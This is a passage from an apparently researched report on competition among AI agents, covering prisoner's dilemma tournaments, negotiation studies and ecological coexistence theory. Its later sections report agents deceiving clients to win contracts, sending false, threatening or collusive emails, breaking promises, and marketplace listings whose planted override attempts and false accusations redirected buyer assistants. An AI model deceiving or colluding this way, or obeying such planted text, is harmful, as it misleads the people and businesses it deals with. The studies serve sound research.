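| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 25% | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 | Tit for tat (3) |
| GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 2 → 3 | 2 → 2 | Bayesian program (7) |
| GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25% | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 | All equal (2 each) |
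| GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 2 → 0 | 2 → 16 | Gemini 2.5 Flash (16) |
| The same, with a random player added back each time | 10% | 2 → 2 | 2 → 3 | Bayesian program and generous tit for tat (4 each) |

Tit for tat copies its opponent's last move, and its generous version sometimes cooperates even after a defection. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its own move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. The Bayesian program estimates which of four simple strategies its opponent is using and plays the best reply.

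A kind of agent with two copies gained a third only if it scored at least about 12% above average, since 2 × 1.12² is about 2.5, and lost one only if it scored at least about 13% below. The agents in the fourth tournament, where nothing changed, may therefore still have differed, but by too little to add or remove a copy.

When matches had a 75% chance of ending after each round, they lasted 1.3 rounds on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated on 2.2% of its moves, and GPT-4o mini on 95.7%. The number of Gemini agents rose from 2 to 4, 8 and 17, then fell to 16, while GPT-4o mini disappeared by the third phase. The only other survivor was a suspicious version of tit for tat, which opens by defecting. Gemini had spread by earning 5 points each time it defected against a cooperator. Once the cooperators were gone, nearly every match was between two defectors, who each earned 1 point per round.

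Longer matches narrowly reversed the order of the two models. In the 10% tournament, GPT-4o mini went from two copies to three, while Gemini stayed at two. Gemini cooperated on 85% of its moves there, so it had adjusted to the conditions far more than GPT-4o mini had.

In the seventh tournament, four copies each of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, the Bayesian program and a random player competed in matches that had a 10% chance of ending after each round. Gemini and the Bayesian program finished with six copies each, Claude with five and GPT-4o mini with three. Claude, which was the most willing to forgive defections, gained a copy, while GPT-4o mini lost one despite cooperating at almost the same overall rate.

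These tournaments don't show whether stronger models displace weaker ones, because the older and newer models never played each other. Payne and Alloui-Cros found that the newer models scored more per round, but in the paired 10% and 25% tournaments together they gained only one extra copy from this. Short programs did better in the long matches. The paper's text describes GPT-3.5 Turbo as declining in the 25% tournament, although the published count for that model stays at two throughout.

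The experimenters ran each core tournament once, so a change of one copy could easily be luck. Gemini's rise from 2 copies to 16 is much harder to attribute to luck, and it came from real play in a changing population. It is reasonable evidence that a model that keeps cooperating can disappear quickly among defectors when matches are short. It is weaker evidence about paid work, where customers can learn an agent's reputation from one another and refuse to deal with it.

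### Strategies that models write

Another approach is to have a model write a complete strategy in advance as a program, which then plays the matches. Willis and colleagues (2025) designed such a test in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, using ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) applied it to four newer models.

Each model wrote 25 aggressive strategies, 25 cooperative ones and 25 neutral ones, and a model from the same company turned them into code. The programs played prisoner's dilemma matches of 1,000 rounds. Zúñiga Bolívar then used the payoffs to simulate a Moran process with 12 agents, each of which had one of the three attitudes and drew a strategy at random for every match. He ran the simulation 500 times per condition, and each run ended when one attitude had taken over. In the noisy conditions, each player's move had a 10% chance of flipping.

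The table gives the percentage of runs with the plainest of the three prompts in which aggressive agents took over. The figures for the two older models come from the original test.

| Model that wrote the strategies | 4 of 12 start aggressive | 4 of 12, with noise | 8 of 12 start aggressive | 8 of 12, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
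| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| If attitude made no difference | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

Without noise, aggressive agents usually did much worse than chance, even when they started in the majority. Two cooperative agents can earn 3 points a round from each other for the whole match, while an aggressive agent that keeps defecting soon provokes retaliation. Noise weakens the cooperative agents' advantage, because an agent that copies its opponent's last move retaliates against accidental defections as well as deliberate ones.

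Asking a model to criticise and rewrite its strategies mainly helped the aggressive ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average payoff of aggressive agents rose from 61% to 91% of the cooperative agents' average. When eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive and there was no noise, the aggressive agents took over in 59% of runs, up from 12%. Better strategies therefore made the population less cooperative, although aggressive agents still won slightly less often than expected by chance.

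There is no clear trend from older to newer models. In the OpenAI line, aggressive takeovers became rarer in every condition in the table. In the Anthropic line, they became rarer without noise but more common with noise. Zúñiga Bolívar reports that a later study by Willis and colleagues, with hundreds of agents and a different selection process, found that newer models made outcomes worse for the group.

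The main limitation is that every population contained strategies from only one model. The competition was between attitudes, so a low figure for GPT-5.4 Mini doesn't mean it would lose to Gemini. Zúñiga Bolívar lists populations that mix models as a question for future work. The selection was also simulated, and each model wrote only one set of 75 strategies. For deployed agents, the results are most useful as a warning that occasional errors can undermine cooperation and that a tool for improving strategies may improve the harmful ones more.

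Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, also had models write programs, but let each player read its opponent's code. All the players used the same model, Kimi-K2, and differed only in their instructions. One kind was told to maximise its payoff, the second to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and the third was allowed to deceive. Each pair played ten times, and the players rewrote their programs after seeing each other's previous code and the results.

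They played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players moved around a grid collecting coins. A player gained one point for collecting a coin of its own colour and lost two if its opponent took one of that colour.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then averaged the payoffs for each pairing and put them into the replicator equation. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers took over from every starting mix. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative kind or the deceptive kind could take over and remain stable, depending on the starting mix. The cooperative kind was probably helped there by simple programs that return cooperation for cooperation, while the Coin Game needs spatial planning that is harder to write as a program.

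Because the model was the same throughout, the winner depended on the game and the initial mix of agents, not on capability. But nobody actually copied or removed an agent, and the calculation allowed for only three kinds of agent. Deployed agents also rarely get to read a rival's full code before dealing with it, so these results can't be carried over to ordinary marketplaces.

### Groups of six with a shared target

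All the language-model tournaments so far consisted of two-player matches. In larger groups, one agent can harm many others at once, and who wins can depend on whether those others are its competitors. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, found an example in 3,950 games played by five commercial models.

Six players started with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reached 120 by the end, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, a catastrophe wiped out everyone's savings with a probability the players knew. An equal split of the target is 20 units each, or 2 per round. Reaching the target is worthwhile for the group only if the risk is above 50%, since below that players do better on average by keeping everything.

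Most of the models hardly responded to the size of the risk. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost always contributed exactly 2 units a round. Qwen3-235B did the same for nine rounds, then usually contributed nothing in the last. Grok 4.20 gave far more than its share, typically about 35 of its 40 units.

In 1,500 of the games, two models shared the six seats in varying proportions. Within a group, the model that contributes less always has the higher expected payoff unless a catastrophe is certain, because everyone faces the same pool and the same risk. Qwen3-235B therefore came out slightly ahead of most of its partners by not making the last payment, even though this often caused the whole group to fail. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

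Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs to calculate what would happen if agents copied one another. An agent compares its average payoff with that of another agent chosen at random, and copies it with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

where Δ is how much more the other agent earns. New models arrive rarely, one agent at a time, and each either takes over the population or disappears before the next arrives. The table shows the model that would hold the population for the largest share of the time in the long run.

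| Risk of catastrophe | Population of 6 | Population of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Qwen3-235B (89%) | Qwen3-235B (100%) |
| 50% | Qwen3-235B (66%) | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (100%) |
| 90% | Qwen3-235B (47%) | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (100%) |

Suppose the risk is 90% and one Qwen agent arrives in a population of Gemini agents, which have been earning 20 units each. In a population of six, all the agents are in the same group. Qwen's arrival cuts the Gemini agents' payoff to 9.16 units each, and the Qwen agent itself earns only 9.52. Because Qwen is 0.36 ahead, a Gemini agent that compares itself with Qwen copies it 59% of the time. If Qwen agents replace all the Gemini agents, each agent earns about 2 units.

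In a population of 30, the game still has six players, and each agent's five partners are drawn at random from the other 29. A Gemini agent meets the single Qwen agent in only 5 of every 29 games on average. It earns 9.16 in those games and 20 in the others, for an average of 18.13. The Qwen agent still earns 9.52 because it damages every group it joins. A Gemini agent would now copy it about once in 5,500 comparisons, because most Gemini agents avoid the harm in any given game and their average payoff is therefore much higher than Qwen's.

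Gemini starts to win in much smaller populations, at seven agents when the risk is 90% and at eight when it is 50%. At 10% risk, missing the target reduces earnings so little that Qwen's small saving is enough for it to win even in the larger population. At that risk, agents in an all-Qwen population earn 19.5 units each and those in an all-Gemini population about 20, though agents that contributed nothing would average 36.

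The order of arrival matters too. At 50% risk, a single Qwen agent has almost no chance of replacing 30 Gemini agents, and a single Gemini agent has only an 8-in-a-million chance of replacing 30 Qwen agents. However, a single Claude Haiku 4.5 agent would replace the Qwen population 52% of the time, and a single Gemini agent would then replace the Haiku population 87% of the time. A model that barely appears in the final results can therefore make the eventual winner's success much more likely.

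Removing a candidate can also change the winner. GPT-5.6 Luna doesn't lead in any row of the table, but it wins the population of six at all three risk levels when Qwen is removed, and the population of 30 at the two higher risk levels when Gemini is removed. Grok's share falls to almost nothing in both populations because it pays too much. Yet a single Grok agent enabled five Qwen agents to reach the target in 25 of 30 games.

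Huynh and colleagues did not rank the models on a separate capability test, so their results can't show whether stronger models gained ground. But an agent can evidently know the better strategy without using it. When the researchers asked the models which of two strategies would earn more, Claude Haiku, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, but they went on contributing about the same amount.

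Commercial models in mixed groups actually made the contributions, so this is stronger evidence of how different models affect one another than the tests with only one model. However, the copying and removal were calculated from about ten games for each mix of two models at each risk level. The calculation also depends on a single prompt. When the experimenters deleted two phrases that hinted at an equal split, Qwen's average contribution rose from 18.4 units to 34.7 and its groups began to reach the target. An owner who made that edit could remove the low contributions that let Qwen win.

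The finding that applies more readily to deployed agents is that selection depends on which agents their owners compare. An owner who copies the top earner in one group of six would often choose Qwen, but when the risk is high, an owner who compares average earnings across many groups would choose Gemini, because the groups without Qwen earn far more.

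## Bargaining, influence and sabotage between unequal agents

In Huynh and colleagues' games, a Qwen agent harmed its whole group by contributing too little to the shared pool, but it did not act against any particular rival. Ecologists call competition indirect when one competitor uses up a resource before another can get it, and direct when one acts on the other. A translation agent competes indirectly with a rival when it wins a job the rival wanted, and directly when it files false complaints about the rival.

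Direct competition can displace an agent that would otherwise do well. In the R* example, B displaced A because a copy of B needed only 3 jobs a day, while a copy of A needed 10. This happened even though A won 2% of the open jobs a day and B won only 1%.

Now suppose every copy of A also files false complaints. Each copy gives up the value of one job a day to do this, and its complaints take 0.05 jobs a day from each copy of B. A then needs 11 jobs per copy and leaves 550 open, and a copy of B could win 5.5 of them. With 60 copies of A running, however, the complaints take away 3 of those 5.5 jobs. The remaining 2.5 are fewer than B needs, so B can't get started.

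The tactic works only if A is already established. With fewer than 50 copies of A, B would still have enough jobs to grow. If B had arrived first, it would have left too few open jobs for A, with or without the complaints. So with the complaints, B wins only if it gets established before A does, whereas it would otherwise have won from any starting point.

An agent's owner can also act directly against a rival. Shahidi and colleagues expect competition among agents to depend partly on whether platforms admit rival agents. A marketplace that sold its own translator could exclude B, however good B's work was.

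### From a better bargain to a smaller rival

Bargaining doesn't fit neatly into either category. When A haggles with a publisher, the publisher pays for A's gain, and the publisher isn't competing for translation work. But A's skill could still displace B in four steps:

1. A gets better prices than B does from customers and suppliers.
2. A's owner accumulates more money.
3. The owner spends it on more copies of A, or on winning more jobs.
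4. Fewer jobs or less computing power are left for B.

Small differences in price can matter a lot when margins are thin. If a job costs either agent $9 to do, and A sells it for $10 while B gets 9.5% less ($9.05), A makes $1 and B makes about 5 cents. A's owner can pay for new copies about twenty times as fast as B's owner can.

However, a seller who bargains well also charges more, so customers who can compare A's price with B's may choose B. A bargaining advantage is therefore safest where the customer has no other seller to deal with, or where A uses it to get cheaper supplies.

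### How much a stronger negotiator gains

The 9.5% figure comes from *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), in which nine models haggled in pairs over 50 products drawn from a set of electronics, vehicles and real estate. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself.

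Zhu and colleagues estimated the cost of using a weaker agent by treating DeepSeek-R1 as strong and three other models as weak. The table covers 39 negotiations that every pairing completed.

| Buyer | Seller | Average discount from retail | Average payment, compared with two strong agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2% more |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | 2% more |
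| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1% more |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14% less |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | 8% less |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | 7% less |

A weak seller lost much more than a weak buyer. The losses in the table are drops in the selling price. The goods cost the same to supply, so profits fell by a larger proportion.

Zhu and colleagues called DeepSeek-R1 strong because it had done well in these same negotiations, so the table can't show that capability, measured separately, predicts bargaining success. Their test of six sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, provides better evidence. Larger versions got better deals in both roles, whether they faced one another or DeepSeek-R1.

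The toughest negotiators didn't always earn the most. GPT-4o mini made the highest profit per completed sale, but it completed too few sales to lead in total profit. OpenAI's o3, the best at holding its price, also closed fewer deals than average. GPT-4.1 balanced price and volume better, and earned 13.3 times as much in total as GPT-3.5. Two weak sellers, GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-7B, sold below cost at rates of about 6% and 8%, compared with under 1% for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1. Selling below cost can bankrupt an agent even when it has no capable rival.

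In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models spent a week buying and selling real belongings on behalf of 69 Anthropic employees, who each had a $100 budget and couldn't intervene. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, it randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5, then its frontier model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku on average, and paid $2.45 less when buying. Each difference is about an eighth of the average price of $20.05. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, while Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals each. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices or the chance of a sale.

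The people with Haiku didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 was fair, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. This could slow displacement, because owners who don't notice they are losing money have little reason to change agents, though they would also go on losing it.

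In these experiments, stronger negotiators got better prices and most of them ended up with more money, which supports the first two steps from bargaining to displacement. But no agent could spend its gains on more copies, and none disappeared because it had lost money. Agents in the Energy Society did stop when they ran out of energy, but they earned that energy by answering questions. We still have to assume that A's owner would reinvest the gains and that B would shrink as a result. Even in Project Deal, Opus's extra deals may not have reduced the number Haiku made.

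### Speed and false claims about rivals

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market in which assistant agents bought restaurant meals or contractors' services from agents representing businesses. Depending on the model and the kind of business, the assistants accepted the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, and rarely accepted the third. A small model that replies in one second could therefore compete indirectly with a better negotiator that needs ten, by winning customers before the other makes an offer.

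The researchers also tested direct attacks by writing misleading descriptions for some of the businesses. These contained invented awards or reviews, false accusations against competitors, or attempts to override the assistant's instructions. When the buyer's assistant was Claude Sonnet 4.5, the dishonest business gained almost nothing. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also mostly resisted, although the strongest attack had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to manipulate, and some attacks diverted all their payments to the dishonest business.

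So whether an honest business kept its customers depended on how capable the *buyer's* agent was. A good translator could lose work to a worse one because its customers use cheap assistants that believe false accusations. The experiment doesn't show how often agents would choose such attacks, since the researchers wrote them. It also doesn't show lasting displacement, because no agent learned from past transactions.

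### Influence without greater capability

An agent can also lose influence when other agents stop listening to it. Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, tested whether agents prefer to listen to more capable ones. Networks of language-model agents grew over 100 steps while the agents answered questions together or debated. At each step, some agents sent messages to others, and each recipient decided how much communication to accept, in terms of text length, further exchanges and reasoning effort. Zhang and Krishnamurthy measured the influence of each type of agent as

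influence = outgoing communication / incoming communication

When two models from the same family shared a network, the stronger one generally gained more influence. For example, GPT-4.1 gained more than GPT-4.1 mini, and Llama 3.3 70B more than Llama 3.1 8B.

Assigned roles could give a weaker model more influence than a stronger one. Zhang and Krishnamurthy first gave every agent the same Gemini model but different instructions. Explainers gained more influence than verifiers, debaters who argued for a position gained more than those who argued against it, and comprehensive analysts gained more than selective ones. The researchers then gave the more influential roles to the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the other roles to Gemini 3.5 Flash. The weaker model generally had more influence.

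An early lead grew partly because the program that chose which types of agent would meet picked a type more often if that type had already communicated more. The measure of influence may also exaggerate the effect of roles. A verifier examines what others send, so it can have a low ratio of outgoing to incoming communication and still do important work. Still, the experiment shows that a better model doesn't guarantee influence. If a publishing agent keeps ignoring B, B's owner might do better to rewrite B's instructions than to pay for a stronger model.

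Influence also affected the quality of the group's answers. Zhang and Krishnamurthy kept the finished networks unchanged and let the agents exchange information for five more rounds. Correct answers spread when reliable agents were central, but when unreliable agents were central, their errors spread. Reducing the favoured role's influence improved results where that role was less reliable and worsened them where it was more reliable.

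### Deception in bidding

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can win contracts by misrepresenting their abilities. In 50 scenarios, two agents bid for a client's contract. Each had a private description of its real abilities, costs and deadlines, but the client saw only what the bidders claimed. After a bidding session, an agent reviewed the session and rewrote its own instructions.

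The table shows results from agents whose instructions neither encouraged nor prohibited deception.

| Model | Contracts won, before and after revision | Sessions with any deception | Turns containing deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% | 52% → 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% | 40% → 60% |
| Kimi-K2 | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% | 44% → 56% |
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% | 64% → 78% |
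| Grok-4 | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% | 36% → 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% | 54% → 70% |

The revised agents won far more contracts, and so had higher fitness in the terms used here, even though their underlying capability hadn't changed.

The results are weaker evidence that deception itself caused the improvement, because the agents had already been deceptive in at least 84% of sessions when they were losing nearly every contract. Their revised pitches may just have been more persuasive. Before any revision, Ying and colleagues also tested seven pairings of models in longer negotiations. Explicit permission to deceive increased deceptive turns in all seven pairings but did not raise the win rate in any of them.

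The agents also didn't have to aim for deception to win. When Ying and colleagues told Gemini to revise its strategy toward honesty, it won every contract. But the auditor, another AI agent that could see the private descriptions, counted over 5 deceptive claims per session from honesty-guided Gemini, compared with about 3.7 from agents revised without guidance. The experiment therefore didn't cleanly compare honest bidders with deceptive ones.

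Ying and colleagues argue that deception transfers better than honesty to new situations. In nine new scenarios, Qwen won 100% of contracts after revising its strategy toward deception and 67% after revising it toward honesty. With so few scenarios, the gap is about three contracts.

They also call deception evolutionarily stable. Maynard Smith and Price's definition would require a few honest bidders to do worse than the deceptive majority. The experiment couldn't test this, because each agent revised its strategy only once and no agent was copied or removed. GPT-4o played both the client and the auditor, and it was one of the more easily manipulated buyers in *Magentic Marketplace*. Deceptive bids might win less often with a client that is harder to fool.

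### Does capability predict misconduct?

Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, found no sign that more capable agents deceived or threatened weaker ones in a simulated vending business. Typically, four agents ran competing machines at the same location for a simulated year. They set their own prices and could email one another or trade money and stock. They had instructions to run a profitable business, which neither encouraged nor prohibited misconduct.

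Li and colleagues used a language model and the simulation's records to classify 2,583 emails sent by rival agents running on 13 models. They counted an email as misaligned if it contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt at collusion, and 12.6% of the emails did. About 65% of the misaligned emails contained false claims, and about 21% proposed or signalled collusion.

To measure capability, Li and colleagues ranked 12 of the models by the profit each had made when running a business alone. The correlation between this ranking and the rate of misaligned emails was −0.07, where 0 means no relationship. They also checked whether stronger agents targeted weaker ones, and found that a larger capability gap multiplied the odds of a misaligned email by 1.04, statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Two other language models reclassified the emails, and the estimates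 based on their labels were also consistent with no effect. But the plausible range for one of these estimates ran from 0.58 to 2.52, so the experiment can't rule out a sizeable effect.

An agent's circumstances predicted misconduct better. The odds of a misaligned email were 1.65 times as high if the recipient had recently sent one to the agent, and 1.58 times as high if the agent was low on stock. The link with low stock was weaker and uncertain when the other two models classified the emails.

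Many of the false claims may have been mistakes. Li and colleagues had summaries of the agent's reasoning for 218 misaligned emails, and found explicit evidence of intent in 33. They found none in the 131 of the 218 that contained false factual claims. Agents may have had intentions that the summaries left out, so these counts are minimums.

The simulation is closer to a test of displacement than the negotiation experiments are, because its agents competed for the same customers and went out of business if they couldn't pay their fees for ten days in a row. Average profit was $1,447 under competition and $3,076 when the same models operated alone. The flagship models' profits fell the most, perhaps because they had more to lose. Under competition, five of the 12 models survived for less time, two survived much longer and five survived equally long. Li and colleagues don't attribute the lower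 profits to misconduct, and their comparison doesn't show which agents displaced which others.

### What could protect the weaker agent

Reputation can make deception unprofitable if customers share what they learn. Suppose an honest translator wins 10% of its bids and a deceptive one wins 40%, but each contract the deceptive one wins carries some chance of exposure, after which nobody hires it again. Over 100 bids, the honest translator expects 10 contracts. The deceptive one expects about 17 if the chance of exposure is 5%, but slightly fewer than 10 if the chance is 10%. Reputation doesn't deter deception if an exposed agent can return under a new name, which is easy for software. It therefore requires reliable identities, and Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to make identity checks cheaper.

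Being able to verify claims helps only if agents use the evidence well. In the vending simulation, agents made 137 false claims about payments, all of which their own bank records could have settled. Yet agents that had just checked the relevant records were no more accurate than those that hadn't. A marketplace would do better to check payment claims automatically than to rely on agents to check them. Giving buyers more offers to compare isn't a substitute for these checks. When the number of search results in *Magentic Marketplace* rose from 3 to 100, the benefit to customers fell by 65% for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.

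Contracts can protect an agent from broken promises. In otherwise neutral emails, the vending agents promised to transfer money or goods, but they kept only 31.5% of the promises that Li and colleagues could check. If the marketplace held A's payment until B delivered, B wouldn't need to judge whether A was trustworthy. A fixed public price would also protect B from customers' stronger negotiators, as long as B refused to haggle.

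None of these experiments tested a coalition of weaker agents against a stronger one. The vending agents proposed agreements on retail prices, which could keep weak sellers in business by stopping others from undercutting them. But customers would pay higher prices, and competition law generally prohibits such agreements between firms. Li and colleagues treated joint purchasing to meet a supplier's minimum order as ordinary cooperation, and small translators could buy computing power together in the same way. They could also share the cost of a strong negotiator. B's owner could keep a cheap model for translating and use a more expensive one only for the few minutes needed to negotiate a price.

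## How less capable agents can survive alongside stronger ones

A weaker agent can survive without ever beating a stronger one if the stronger one leaves it enough work to cover its costs. In one such case, from the earlier table of outcomes for translation agents A and B, both persisted when each copy held back copies of its own agent more than copies of the other. The ecologist Peter Chesson built on the same equations to work out how large a disadvantage a competitor can survive.

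### Fitness ratio and niche overlap

Chesson's coexistence theory weighs two quantities against each other. The fitness ratio, κ, compares the overall competitive strength of the two kinds, including their costs. The further it is from 1, the stronger the push toward exclusion. The niche overlap, ρ, is 0 when the two kinds never compete and 1 when each limits its rival as much as itself. A low overlap gives each kind an advantage when it is rare, because it then mostly meets the other kind, which hardly limits it. Both kinds persist when

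ρ < κ < 1/ρ

*A native annual forb locally excludes a closely related introduced species* applies this condition to two wildflowers. It also uses the equivalent test, which is whether each species can increase when it is rare and the other is common.

The condition follows from the two invasion rules for A and B. A can grow when rare if K₁ is greater than α₁₂K₂, and B can if K₂ is greater than α₂₁K₁. Together these give

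α₁₂ < K₁/K₂ < 1/α₂₁

Multiplying all three terms by √(α₂₁/α₁₂) turns the outer two into ρ and 1/ρ, where ρ = √(α₁₂α₂₁). The middle term becomes the fitness ratio:

κ = (K₁/K₂) × √(α₂₁/α₁₂)

A is therefore the stronger competitor if the marketplace can support more copies of it, or if it hurts B more than B hurts it. The four earlier cases, with room for 100 copies of A alone or 80 of B alone, look like this in Chesson's terms:

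| α₁₂ and α₂₁ | Niche overlap | Fitness ratio | Ratios that allow coexistence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1.25 | None | A excludes B |
| 1.5 and 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.87 to 1.15 | B excludes A |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 to 2 | Both persist |
| 1.5 and 1.2 | 1.34 | 1.12 | None | Whichever is established first wins |

Two agents with an overlap of 0.8 can coexist if their fitness ratio is between 0.8 and 1.25, while an overlap of 0.3 widens that range to between 0.3 and 3.33. Suppose the marketplace could support 150 copies of A alone or 100 of B alone, and each affects the other equally, so the ratio is 1.5. B disappears if the overlap is 0.8, but if it is 0.3, the marketplace settles at about 132 copies of A and 60 of B. If A then improves until the marketplace could support 300 copies of it alone, B still survives at that same overlap, but with only 11 copies.

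Eleven copies could easily disappear through bad luck. In *Effects of niche overlap on coexistence, fixation and invasion*, Badali and Zilman (2020) study how one kind can take over by chance even when the mixture is stable according to the equations, and how this depends on niche overlap.

B's owner can cut B's running costs or move B into patents, which A handles badly. *Mechanisms promoting biodiversity in ecosystems* calls the first kind of response equalizing, because it brings the fitness ratio closer to 1, and the second stabilizing, because it reduces the overlap. If A and B overlap completely, equalizing only slows B's exclusion unless their fitness becomes exactly equal. Even so, equalizing may matter more in practice. In laboratory contests between a yeast and a bacterium, *Species interactions constrain adaptation and preserve ecological stability* found that fitness differences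 explained 48% of the variation in how strongly the two coexisted, while niche differences explained 8.5%.

### What counts as a niche

For software, a niche can come from anything that makes a buyer prefer the weaker agent or keeps the stronger one away.

| Source of the niche | Why the stronger agent doesn't get the work | What could end the niche |
|---|---|---|
| Task difficulty | Both succeed at easy jobs, so extra capability has no value | The stronger agent becomes as cheap |
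| Price | The buyer can't afford it | Its costs fall |
| Speed | It replies too slowly | Faster chips or a faster version |
| Privacy | The buyer won't send documents to its owner | Its owner lets buyers run it themselves |
| Local hardware | It doesn't fit on a phone or laptop | Better devices or a smaller version |
| Legal permission | It lacks approval for the work or the country | Approval |

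Being different does not by itself protect a weaker agent. If A is cheaper, faster and more accurate than B, and buyers can use A anywhere, B's different style protects it only if some buyers prefer that style. The boundary also moves whenever either agent becomes cheaper or more reliable, as in the break-even calculation.

Timing can also give a weaker agent a niche. If the stronger agent runs out of capacity every weekday afternoon, the weaker one can pick up the overflow. Ecologists call a related mechanism the storage effect, in which competitors do well at different times and each can last through its bad periods. Software can do this easily because an agent's owner can switch off idle copies and restart them the next afternoon.

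Usage data suggest that task difficulty and price matter a great deal. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one interface, and rates models by a composite score from eight benchmarks. In the month to 6 December 2025, the average model used for programming scored 0.51 and the average for translation scored 0.32, while the best model available scored above 0.7. Translation customers paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens, compared with $1.40 for search engine optimisation.

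The translation figures also show that models can coexist across the whole market while one model nearly excludes the others from a particular kind of work. Demirer and colleagues measured concentration by summing squared market shares, on a scale where a monopoly scores 10,000. Translation scored close to 8,000, which means the leader held roughly 80% to 90% of the tokens. Since the average score in translation was so low, that leader was probably a model far below the frontier. Translation is a small category on OpenRouter, though, so a few large customers could account for much of this concentration.

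Less capable agents can also survive by doing work that stronger agents are not allowed to do. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic and found that roleplay made up about half the use of open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download). They attribute this partly to looser content filters. If they are right, some roleplay work is available to weaker models because the developers of stronger ones have chosen not to offer it.

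### Routers and cascades

A router or a cascade can sort jobs by difficulty for buyers. A cascade gives each job to a cheap model first, checks the answer, and passes the job to a stronger model only if the check fails.

Take the weak and strong agents from the break-even calculation, which cost $0.05 and $0.50 per attempt and succeed 60% and 95% of the time. If a check costs v and never makes a mistake, a cascade costs on average

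0.05 + v + (0.40 × 0.50) = 0.25 + v

Out of 1,000 jobs in the cascade, the weak agent attempts all of them and finishes 600, and the strong agent attempts the 400 that the weak one failed. Because the strong agent attempts every failed job, the cascade gets at least 95% of jobs right. It is also cheaper than sending every job to the strong agent, which costs $0.50 per job, if a check costs less than $0.25.

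The weak agent keeps its place as long as

(c₂ + v) / q₂ < c₁

where c₂ and q₂ are its cost and success rate and c₁ is the strong agent's cost. If the strong agent's cost falls from $0.50 to $0.10, the cascade saves money only if a check costs less than one cent. A check that passes bad answers makes the cascade look cheaper than it is, since the buyer pays for those errors later.

Stable coexistence requires that a weak agent do better when it is rare, and a router can also make this happen. Suppose a router sends 300 easy jobs a day to B, and each copy of B needs 3 jobs a day to cover its costs. With 100 copies, B just breaks even. If half of them fail, each of the remaining 50 gets 6 jobs a day, and B's owner can afford to start more. Adding copies of A doesn't take jobs from B, because the router doesn't send A the easy ones. But a router that learns from past results may stop sending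 jobs to an agent that has become rare.

Altman's figures for the first week of ChatGPT's router show that the use of reasoning models had risen, but even among Plus subscribers only 24% used one on a given day. The router therefore left most users with the cheaper kind of model, though it probably moved some work to reasoning models. The figures count users, not queries, so they don't show how the work was divided. Aubakirova and colleagues also describe light tasks going to cheaper, faster models under tiered offerings such as Google's, but they didn't measure how many.

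If a new model does B's easy jobs for half the price, the router's operator can replace B the same day. Routing therefore gives more reason to expect that some cheap model will survive than that B will.

### Comparative advantage

Economists have a more general argument for why a weaker producer can keep working. Suppose A is better than B at translating both contracts and product descriptions:

| | Contracts per hour | Descriptions per hour | Descriptions given up for each contract |
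|---|---|---|---|
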